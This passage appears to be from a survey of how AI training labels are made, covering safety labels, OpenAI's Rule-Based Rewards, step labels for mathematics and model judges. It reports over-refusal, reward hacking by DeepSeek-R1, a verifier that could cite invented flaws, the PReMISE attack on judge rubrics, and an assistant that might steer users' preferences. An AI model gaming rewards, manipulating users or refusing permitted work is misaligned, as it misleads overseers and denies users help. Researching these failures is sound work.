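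Regardless of these results, separate labels have the advantage that developers can combine them later however they choose, whereas they can't recover the two judgments from a combined label. For example, *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) tested a "safe-first" rule as a baseline. The rule prefers the more helpful answer if both are safe, and the less harmful one otherwise.

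### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta made a similar choice for its Llama 2 chat models at about the same time. *Llama 2* (2023) describes annotating helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines for each, and collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons in total. Meta trained a reward model for each, reasoning that a single model might struggle to reward both full answers and appropriate refusals.

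| Reward model | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs | Accuracy on safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% |

The safety model was much worse than the helpfulness model at judging helpfulness, but the helpfulness model was nearly as good as the safety model at judging safety. The gap in judging safety was larger on pairs that annotators had marked as clear-cut, where the safety model scored 94.3% and the helpfulness model 89.9%.

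Meta used only the safety score if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and only the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers with safety scores below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low.

### The price, the limit and the judges

Separate labels require more work because annotators must make two rankings and three safety checks for a prompt with three answers, instead of one ranking. Dai and colleagues' annotators earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, less than a tenth of Mercor's average, but the researchers still called the total cost substantial. Neither of their comparisons tested whether spending the same money on more combined labels would have closed the gap. Extra labels would have reduced random error, but not differences in how annotators weigh help against harm.

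Someone still has to decide how to trade helpfulness against safety. In Safe RLHF, the researchers did this by setting the cost limit at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. A set limit is easier to inspect and change than thousands of private decisions, but a cost of −3 has no obvious meaning outside the model.

A limit on the average cost also allows some harmful answers. For example, nine answers with a cost of −4 and one harmful answer with a cost of 6 average exactly −3. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet even the average limit. The paper proposes a version that must meet the limit with high probability.

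Finally, the labels reflect the views of a narrow group of judges. Ji and colleagues acknowledge in *BeaverTails* that their 70 or so annotators had similar cultural backgrounds. For Safe RLHF, a local company recruited about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the researchers' answer key at least 90% of the time. This test screens out careless workers, but also people who disagree with the researchers about what is harmful.

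The definitions of harm can be contentious too. PKU-SafeRLHF lists "discussing private reactionary topics" as a minor case of endangering national security, and unauthorised protests as a case of disrupting public order. Annotators in other countries might label some of these safe. *CourtGuard* (2026) found that many of the dataset's safety labels changed systematically under a stricter policy, especially for neutral factual answers that could still help someone cause harm.

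*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreements about safety to mistakes, ambiguous instructions and real differences in values. Developers can reduce mistakes with better training and ambiguity with clearer wording, but when values differ they have to decide whose to follow. Asking about safety separately means annotators don't have to weigh it against helpfulness, but all three sources of disagreement remain.

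## A written safety policy as the judge in OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

OpenAI tried to deal with ambiguous safety instructions by writing its policy in enough detail for a model to apply. Its method, Rule-Based Rewards, checks each answer against short yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology". OpenAI has used the method since it launched GPT-4 in 2023, according to *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

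### Why human safety labels went out of date

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) give two main reasons for using a written safety policy as the judge. Safety policies change as models improve and people find new uses for them, which can make labels from an old policy wrong. Annotators also fill gaps in their instructions with their own habits. In one experiment, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not help a user in another country.

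Fixing either problem often means relabelling the data. For OpenAI's human-labelled data, experienced annotators sampled four answers to each of about 6,700 safety-related prompts, rated every answer from 1 to 7, and supplied an ideal answer for each prompt. If each prompt took ten minutes, relabelling the set after a policy change would take about 1,100 hours.

The first model trained on these labels refused every safe request in the test set, even though the labels made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The instructions had called for varied answers but hadn't specified how many safe prompts should include a refusal as a bad example. Only a third did, so the reward model was trained on three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers found the problem only after reinforcement learning had finished, and fixed it by adding a stock refusal to the poor answers for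 each safe prompt.

Mu and colleagues objected to general principles like those in Anthropic's constitution because a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what is harmful. They wanted rules that specified which requests to refuse and in what style.

### From a policy to a score

OpenAI's example policy sorts requests about erotic content, hate speech, crime and self-harm into categories, and assigns each category one of three kinds of response.

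| Response | Example of a request | Ideal answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | instructions for a crime | a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help |
| Soft refusal | a user asks how to harm themselves | an empathetic apology and gentle encouragement to seek help, but no methods |
| Comply | a summary of a news story about a crime | a full answer |

The last kind includes requests that only sound dangerous. The model trained on human labels refused to explain the best strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

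The method then scores an answer in five steps:

1. Researchers break the policy into 21 yes-or-no statements, called propositions. Some describe faults, such as judgmental language, and others describe things a good answer needs.
2. A grader model reads the prompt, the answer and one proposition, and replies yes or no. A program records the probability of "yes".
3. The program combines these probabilities into five classes, ranging from "ideal" to "contains disallowed content".
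4. A formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
5. The program adds this rule score to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons.

Mu and colleagues split the policy into single propositions because language models judged these more accurately than they rated an answer against the whole policy. The grader was a model trained only to be helpful, and it was more precise at spotting disallowed content.

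The researchers marked each relevant proposition true or false by hand for 518 answers, then reworded the grader's prompts until its verdicts matched theirs well. The largest grader reached an average accuracy of 93.6%, compared with 74.8% for the next size down. The largest grader was less accurate, at 82.9%, when judging whether an answer fully complied with the request.

The weights needed no further human labels. For each prompt, a model wrote several answers to order. For a request that should get a hard refusal, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with disallowed content, so the correct ranking was known in advance. Fitting the weights means lowering this penalty over all pairs:

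penalty = max(0, 1 + total score of worse answer − total score of better answer)

The penalty disappears once the better answer leads by at least one point. Each kind of response has only about 20 weights, which a laptop can fit in a couple of minutes.

### One request worked through

Suppose a user asks for malicious code disguised as a website, a request that calls for a hard refusal. The model replies that it is sorry, it can't help, and the request is reprehensible. The grader assigns a probability of 0.95 to an apology, 0.98 to a refusal, 0.90 to judgmental language, and 0.01 to disallowed content.

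With only these four propositions and three of the classes, the program would calculate:

- **ideal** (apology, refusal, no judgment, nothing disallowed): 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.092
- **unacceptable** (judgmental, nothing disallowed): 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891
- **disallowed**: 0.01

Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives 0.093, 0.897 and 0.010. In one experiment, Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 1 for ideal, −1/3 for unacceptable and −1 for disallowed. Those weights give:

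rule score = 0.093 − 0.897/3 − 0.010 = −0.22

The table compares this reply with two others, using invented helpfulness scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Rule score | Total | Total with rule score × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, polite refusal | −0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 4.3 |
| Judgmental refusal | −0.2 | −0.22 | −0.42 | −1.3 |
| The malicious code | 2.0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −3.0 |

With the original weights, the code ranks first because the helpfulness model scores it so highly. Multiplying the rule score by five puts the answers in the right order, with gaps of more than one point. Fitting instead adjusts each weight separately. When the researchers multiplied their hand-set weights by ten, the trained model was about as safe as one trained on human labels, but it refused more safe requests than the model with fitted weights.

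### Rules compared with human labels

Mu and colleagues trained three models of about GPT-4's size. One used only helpfulness data, one added human safety labels, and one added the rules.

| | Helpfulness data only | With human safety labels | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human safety data | none | four rated answers for each of about 6,700 prompts | 518 labelled answers |
| Answers without disallowed content | 93.6% | 100% | 97.3% |
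| Safe requests not refused | 98.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% |
| F1 score for the two rows above | 95.8 | 91.7 | 97.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU test) | 75.9% | 75.6% | 74.4% |

Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. They were very familiar with the policy, so their verdicts measure how well the models followed it, not whether the policy was good. The models' knowledge scores were within the margin of error of each other, as were their scores on three other capability tests.

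The F1 score is the harmonic mean of safety and willingness to answer, and treats them as equally important. By this measure, the model trained only on helpfulness data beats the one trained on human safety labels. A developer more worried about dangerous answers might prefer the model trained on human labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 flagged 1.2% of that model's answers, compared with 4.8% for the model trained with rules and 14.3% for the one trained only on helpfulness data.

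Human labels might also have done better than the comparison suggests, since part of their weakness came from a shortage of bad refusals, which the researchers had only partly fixed. A smaller model trained on just 518 human-rated answers did slightly worse on both safety and over-refusal than models trained with the rules or the full human set, though this comparison is rough because different annotators labelled the two human sets. The rules also reduced the need for human labels only on safety, because the helpfulness reward model still depended on a much larger set of human comparisons.

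Rules can also help make outdated labels usable. Mu and colleagues added rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which had made the assistant refuse too often. The new assistant was safer, and its over-refusals fell by 10%.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

OpenAI's next policy change would have made many human labels obsolete. Under the 2024 rules, an ideal hard refusal stopped after the apology and the refusal, and adding "However, you might find this information useful" was a fault. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes training GPT-5 to offer this kind of help.

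The older approach had taught models to judge the request more than the answer. OpenAI's o3 model received two requests for the same calculations for remotely igniting a pyrotechnic charge. It fully answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

The test under the new policy is whether an answer would make it materially easier to cause harm. The model can now answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods, but not with usable instructions. If the user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should still refuse.

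Each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Safety measures how well the answer follows the written policy for that kind of request. Helpfulness is high if the answer does what the user asked or offers useful, safe alternatives. The two scores are then multiplied:

reward = helpfulness × safety

These invented scores for answers to one risky request show the effect.

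| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Rule-Based Rewards adds the scores, so a very helpful answer can make up for a safety penalty unless the weights are large enough. Multiplying the scores prevents this for serious violations, because a safety score of 0 always gives a reward of 0. An answer with a smaller violation can still get a higher reward than a safer one, as the last row shows, so the result depends on how strictly the safety judge scores borderline answers.

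Yuan and colleagues tested the change on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with a reasoning model as the judge. They first compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The new method made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear and left them about as safe otherwise. On malicious requests, the safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2, so the model could gain a point just by adding advice.

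GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones, though the two models differed in many other ways. On questions related to biological weapons, the judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### Fewer rules in the 2026 Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models now need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover.

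According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision removed most of the detailed style guidance, leaving models to adapt to people's preferences, but kept firm safety boundaries. OpenAI also said that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec and that it was exploring new ways to teach them the values.

The change may be smaller than it sounds. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions and calls them similar in philosophy and practice. The absolute prohibitions are the same, and the five values still work as rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character. Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treated "love humanity" and "be curious" as matters of style, and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases.

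Broad values are harder to turn into labels than the 2024 propositions. A grader can check for a short apology fairly reliably, but "act with care" leaves the grader the kind of discretion that Mu and colleagues criticised in Anthropic's principles. Stronger graders may need less detail, since accuracy on the propositions rose steeply with model size. The Spec describes the model's behaviour, though, so a developer can still grade answers with detailed rules while asking the model to use judgment.

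### When the shared rule is wrong

A flawed rule biases the score of every answer the grader checks with it, whereas an annotator who misreads the policy affects only their own labels. Running the grader more times does not remove the bias. Anthropic limited this risk by drawing its principles at random, but Rule-Based Rewards applies the same rules to every answer of a given kind.

Under OpenAI's rules for soft refusals, answers lose marks for providing resources such as web links, and one sample answer lost marks for giving a US hotline number. This blanket rule discourages giving numbers that would be useless abroad, but it also discourages giving the right number to a user in the United States.

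Human labels have a similar weakness because annotators share instructions. The missing guidance about refusals distorted the whole human-labelled set. Rules are easier to repair because a reworded proposition applies to all the data at once, but the language model must still be retrained before its behaviour changes.

A rule can also be sound but easy to exploit. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, tested policy-level rubrics, which are meant for many prompts rather than one. An attacker model wrote answers designed to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, a judge model scored them out of 10, and a verifier model that wasn't shown the scores checked whether they broke the criterion. The "fool rate" is the share of attacks that scored at least 7 and that the verifier confirmed.

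Rubrics that Roy and colleagues derived from human preferences had a fool rate of 46.4%. Some vaguer rubrics did better, because precise criteria gave the attacker a clearer target. The researchers then had a model edit the criteria, for example by capping the score or naming things not to reward. This lowered the fool rate to 36.0%. Agreement between judges barely changed, falling from 0.531 to 0.519 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. More aggressive editing lowered the fool rate to 29.9%, but agreement fell to 0.488.

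Agreement was a poor guide to which rubrics were safe to use. Judges agreed much more when using rubrics from the Inverse Constitutional AI method (0.558) than those from the Auto-Rubric method (0.319), but the Inverse Constitutional AI rubrics also had a higher fool rate (51.7% versus 29.7%).

The exact rates are uncertain because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits the verifier reported. Roy and colleagues exclude rules that should override people's preferences, such as hard safety limits, so their results apply only indirectly to OpenAI's rules. They also did not train models against the rubrics, and training might lead to different exploits.

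People who haven't read a policy can help find its flaws. Yuan and colleagues had three to five outside reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, compare answers to each of 2,000 prompts, mostly about illegal behaviour. When the models differed only in safety training, reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the old model, which was trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of pairs and the old one in 30%. These averages support the new policy overall, but they could hide a bad rule that affects only a few kinds of request.

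## Labelling each step of a mathematical solution in PRM800K

Labelling mathematics involves less argument over standards than labelling safety. If a problem has a known answer, a program can check a model's final answer against it at almost no cost. In 2023 OpenAI nevertheless had people judge about 800,000 individual steps of model-written solutions. The dataset, PRM800K, is named after the process reward model, which learns from step labels. An outcome reward model learns only from whether each solution's final answer was right.

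Step labels are worth paying for because a wrong step can lead to a right answer. Suppose a bag holds 64 marbles, 16 of them red, and a model must calculate what percentage are red.

| Step | Step label | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The red share is 16/64. | right | |
| 2. Cancel the two 6s, which leaves 1/4. | wrong | |
| 3. 1/4 is 25%. | none, if the judge stops at the first error | right |

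Cancelling digits is nonsense. With 62 marbles in the bag, the same trick would have given 50%. The outcome label still marks the solution as a success, so training on that label would reward the trick.

### How the labellers worked

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used a version of GPT-4 to write solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students. The model put each step on its own line. The labellers came from the data company Scale AI and had to reach 75% agreement on a screening test. They gave each step one of three labels:

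- **positive** for a correct and reasonable step
- **negative** for an incorrect or unreasonable one
- **neutral** for an ambiguous one, such as a step that is subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea

The neutral label let the researchers decide later whether to count doubtful steps as right or wrong. The labelling instructions defined it a little differently, as a reasonable step that adds nothing, so some steps may have been labelled neutral because they were padding, even if the labeller had no doubt about them.

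The researchers used labels only up to the first incorrect step. This made the comparison with outcome labels fairer, because the only extra information was the location of the first mistake. It also kept the work manageable. Without a known answer, a person has to find a mistake to show that a solution is wrong, so an outcome label would take about as much effort as labelling the steps up to that mistake. Step labels take more effort than outcome labels only when a program can check the answer.

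The labellers produced 1,085,590 labels, and about 800,000 remained after filtering. The remaining labels covered 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or roughly 11 steps per solution. If each step took a minute to judge, the filtered set would represent about 13,300 hours of work. A client might pay $75 an hour for a generalist who earns $50, and at that rate the work would cost about $1 million.

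### Choosing which solutions to label

Labelling obvious mistakes would have wasted much of that money, so Lightman and colleagues looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions to label. Their best reward model so far had scored these solutions highly, but a free check showed that the final answers were wrong. The reward model therefore had to be mistaken about at least one step in each solution. The researchers retrained the model several times during the project and used each new version to find more of them.

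Collecting a second human-labelled dataset without favouring convincing wrong-answer solutions was too expensive, so "Let's Verify Step by Step" estimated the benefit of this selection using a model as the labeller. A small reward model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 more for each problem. In each training set, 80% of the solutions were the wrong-answer solutions this model rated most convincing, and the other 20% were the most convincing of those left. The large reward model trained on PRM800K then labelled the steps.

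Selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient, so 1,000 selected solutions were as useful as about 2,600 random ones. This figure comes from comparing the slopes of two fitted lines. The largest selected set fell slightly below its line, possibly because it used up a fifth of the available solutions and so lacked variety. Retraining the small selector along the way was unstable and brought no improvement. The 2.6 figure may not apply to human labellers, who could find convincing mistakes harder to spot than a model does.

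### What the step labels achieved

To compare the reward models, the researchers generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, had each model pick one solution per problem, and checked the final answers of the chosen solutions. The step-trained model scored each solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that the individual steps were correct. Five steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.77, but lowering one to 0.2 reduces the score to 0.16.

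| Method of selection | Problems solved, MATH | Problems solved, recent science and maths exams |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, step labels | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Reward model, outcome labels | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Most common final answer | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The reward model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 29 more of the 500 MATH problems than the one trained on outcome labels. It also did better on 234 exam questions with 100 solutions each, which suggests that the advantage was not limited to the kind of problem the labellers had seen.

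The two reward models had learned from different solutions, though. The outcome-trained model had 100 random solutions per problem, about ten times as many as the step-trained model, while the human labels were concentrated on wrong solutions that looked convincing. To isolate the effect of the labels, the researchers trained smaller reward models on the same solutions, again using the large step-trained model instead of people to label the solutions. Models trained on step labels performed better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size.

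In the smaller experiment, the large model also produced outcome labels by marking a whole solution wrong if it found a bad step. These labels worked noticeably better than checking the final answer, so lucky answers like the 25% above explain part of the weakness of ordinary outcome labels. Step labels did better still, which suggests that knowing where the mistake was also helped.

### Similar answers but different reasoning

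DeepMind had found a much smaller advantage the year before. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Annotators with access to a reference answer marked the first major mistake in each solution. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step.

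| What the model learned from | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions by people | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Worked solutions by people | reward model, outcome labels | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions by people | reward model, step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

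The models in the first two rows gave wrong answers at similar rates, but the one trained on final answers reasoned badly far more often. In one case it stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still concluded correctly that a man uses 12 face masks every two days.

The last two rows compare the two kinds of reward model directly, and the results hardly differ. One reason is that the outcome-trained reward model had learned to judge steps to some extent. Its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a correct answer.

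The human dataset was also small, with 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions, about 2% of the number in PRM800K. Lightman and colleagues had a stronger model, more labels and harder problems, any of which could explain their larger gain. But they checked only final answers, so their 78.2% does not measure how many of the chosen solutions were correct at every step.

### Replacing people with rollouts

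Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, tried to get step labels from the free check on the final answer. Their method judges a step by what happens after it:

1. A program cuts a solution off after the step.
2. A language model, the "completer", finishes the solution eight times. Each attempt is called a rollout.
3. The program checks the eight final answers.
4. A soft label records the share that are right. A hard label counts the step as good if at least one is right.

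If three of a step's eight rollouts succeed, its soft label is 0.375 and its hard label is "good". A ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts, which the researchers considered computationally heavy but still much cheaper than human labelling. They labelled about 440,000 solutions this way.

Reward models trained on the hard labels outperformed those trained on outcome labels. Using them to choose among 256 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gave 44.5% accuracy on the MATH test problems, compared with 40.4% for outcome-trained reward models and 39.4% for a majority vote. Using them as the reward in reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% for an outcome-trained reward model.

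The researchers checked the labels by judging 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. Hard labels from four rollouts were right 86% of the time. The training labels are probably less accurate, because a 7-billion-parameter completer produced them, many on harder problems, while the check used a 70-billion-parameter completer and easy problems.

More rollouts did not make the hard labels more accurate. If a completer has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer after a wrong step, four rollouts would label the step "good" 19% of the time, and eight would do so 34% of the time. A correct step early in a hard problem can also be mislabelled. If the completer has only a 10% chance of finishing correctly from there, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time and the step is labelled "bad". In the marble problem, every competent completer turns 1/4 into 25%, so the step that cancels the 6s would always be labelled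 "good".

### Three sources of step labels compared

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, also started with rollout labels but were disappointed with the results. Their paper, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compares rollout labels with labels from a model judge and with the human labels in PRM800K. The team tested each reward model by having it choose the best of eight solutions, as in the earlier studies, and by running it on ProcessBench, which requires finding the first wrong step or recognising that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions.

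| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Right answers, best of eight | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

On the Qwen team's own data, rollouts were the best source of labels for choosing answers and the worst for finding mistakes. The differences in choosing answers (third column) are small, and a simple majority vote did better than all four, at 66.2%. The differences in finding mistakes (last column) are large, and human labels did best with less than a third as much data. The human labels also transferred best to harder olympiad problems, although they covered only MATH problems.

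Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the two tests are scored. Best-of-eight selection counts only the final answer, so a reward model loses a point when it rejects a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong steps. On ProcessBench solutions of this kind, the model trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels located the mistake in 3.8% of cases, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. Several publicly available step models had gone back towards judging outcomes rather than steps. In four of them, the lowest score in a solution fell on its final step more than 40% of the time.

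The comparison only partly isolates the effect of the judge, because people labelled one set of solutions while the rollouts and the model judge both labelled another. On that shared set, the model judge was clearly better than the rollouts at finding mistakes.

The researchers combined the two methods by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the model judge agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. A reward model trained on this subset found mistakes about as well as one trained on all the model judge's labels. After this filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones, the opposite of Anthropic's result for harmlessness. Soft labels suit preferences on which reasonable judges might disagree, but a valid step is still valid even if a completer often fails to finish the problem from there.

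Two public reward models were trained on a larger filtered set. The bigger one scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.9 for Qwen's earlier outcome-trained model of the same size. At choosing the best of eight answers, the bigger model and Qwen's earlier one were nearly equal, at 69.3% and 68.9%. For a developer who only needs right answers, that 0.4-point difference would hardly justify hundreds of thousands of step labels.

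### After DeepSeek-R1

Most developers of reasoning models reached the same conclusion in 2025. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 model, by reinforcement learning with simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. According to *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), R1's success made this approach standard for open models.

DeepSeek tried step reward models early in the project but abandoned them, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the reasons. Outside tidy school problems, steps are hard to define, and it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned judge of steps also needs regular retraining and is prone to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes such hacking with another learned judge, a reward model for helpfulness, whose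 scores rose while performance on complex reasoning fell.

A check on the final answer is harder to game but gives no credit for a good start. For *VeriGate* (2026), the open question is therefore how to add step scores without losing the reliability of the final check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes one approach for computer code that rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct, so a program that fails its tests earns nothing for plausible-looking steps.

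*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to get step judgments without step labels. A model judge reasons in writing, gives a verdict on every step, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards only that last prediction. Checking steps carefully should make the prediction more accurate, so the judge should learn to do it. This incentive is weaker where wrong steps often lead to right answers, which is also where step labels would be most useful.

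### Proofs

A proof has no final answer to compare, since the problem usually states the conclusion. Step labels can therefore add much more for proofs, but they also cost more. For *Hard2Verify*, mathematicians, most with advanced degrees, judged proofs and other solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had written for recent olympiad and university competition problems. They could consult official solutions, which don't exist for unsolved problems.

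Labelling 1,860 steps took more than 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step including three rounds of review. At Mercor's average pay and margin, a client would pay more than $40 for each step label and nearly $400 for each solution. A set the size of PRM800K would cost about $34 million.

Unlike OpenAI's labellers, these annotators judged every step and marked a step wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake. A model can get most of its steps right and still produce few correct proofs. In this dataset, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

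Pandit and colleagues used the labels to test 29 automatic judges. Qwen's larger step model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 on the same task with these labels, and many weaker judges approved nearly every step. GPT-5 reached 86.5% accuracy on single steps, averaged over correct and incorrect ones. At this price, human step labels make more sense for testing judges than for training them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses the set to test a checker that rewrites a proof as separate modules and verifies each one.

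DeepSeek used a coarser label that still led to detailed checking. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), experts scored whole proofs as 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 if fatally flawed. A verifier model learned to list a proof's flaws and then predict the score. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's, so predicting 0.5 for a proof worth 0 earned half the reward.

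This left a loophole, because the verifier could predict the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist. The researchers therefore had experts grade the verifier's written criticisms too, trained a second model on those grades, and made its score part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although these figures came from the second model itself. The verifier still scored proofs as accurately as before.

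For the last two rounds of training, the two models replaced the experts. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the second model reviewed any flaws it reported. If the second model confirmed enough of the reviews with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. They report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figure.

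The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. Experts confirmed those results but had never labelled proofs step by step for the training, which suggests that written criticism of a whole proof can provide much of the benefit of step labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) cites recent work on another way to avoid human labelling, which uses formal verification tools to train judges of steps.

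### Long agent tasks

An AI agent that works for hours may take hundreds of actions before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, so a single outcome label gives it little guidance. But single actions are hard to judge. If an agent looking for a software bug opens the wrong file, that may be a mistake or a sensible way to rule something out. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that developers therefore have to estimate an action's value from later outcomes, which brings back the weakness of rollouts. It proposes having a program check each operation against its declared inputs and outputs. This check is reliable, but it only establishes that an operation was well formed, so opening the wrong file would pass.

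Larger units may be easier to judge. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, list several methods that give agents separate criteria for each stage of a task, whereas rubrics such as HealthBench's cover a whole answer. They point out that this works only if the task divides into meaningful stages.

Judging actions may also be safer. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction, which could learn to steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judged each action on its merits, a later change in their preferences would not raise the reward for the action that caused it. The researchers did not test this, and could not have done so with grade-school mathematics. They expect a wider gap between good outcomes and good conduct outside mathematics, because manipulating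 a user can raise a satisfaction score, whereas a wrong step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong.

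## Judging answers to questions the judge cannot solve

The mathematicians who labelled proof steps for *Hard2Verify* could consult official solutions. Most judges have no such solutions, so they must either solve the problem themselves or decide how far to trust the answer they are judging. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters by comparing model judges' verdicts on questions the judges could answer with their verdicts on questions they could not.

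### Two hundred questions in finance and mathematics

Analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 questions that require both business knowledge and calculation. One is about how a telephone lease affects a business's 2023 accounts. The lease runs for two years from April 2023, and the business pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 in both March 2024 and March 2025. The correct method spreads the $21,000 evenly over the two years, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. A judge who doesn't know the accounting rule could easily accept $3,000, the amount the business paid that year.

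An expert also wrote a reference answer to each question, and colleagues checked it at least twice. Each question took about an hour to create. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the test set in Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study. GPT-4 had written the original reference answers for these, and 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it is 3. The researchers corrected the faulty answers by hand.

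Six models answered all 200 questions. Three annotators labelled each of the 1,200 answers as correct, incorrect or "not sure", and counted an answer as incorrect if it contained a single mistake. All three agreed on 54% of the answers. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases that had no clear verdict.

The annotators could see the reference and were told to grade as if it were correct, even if they spotted an error in it. A mistake in a reference could therefore lead the annotators and the model judge to the same wrong grade, which would count as agreement. Even checked references contain small errors. One published example uses an appraised value of $550,744,249, while the question gives $550,750,000, although the rounded answer is the same.

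### Agreement on questions the judge got wrong

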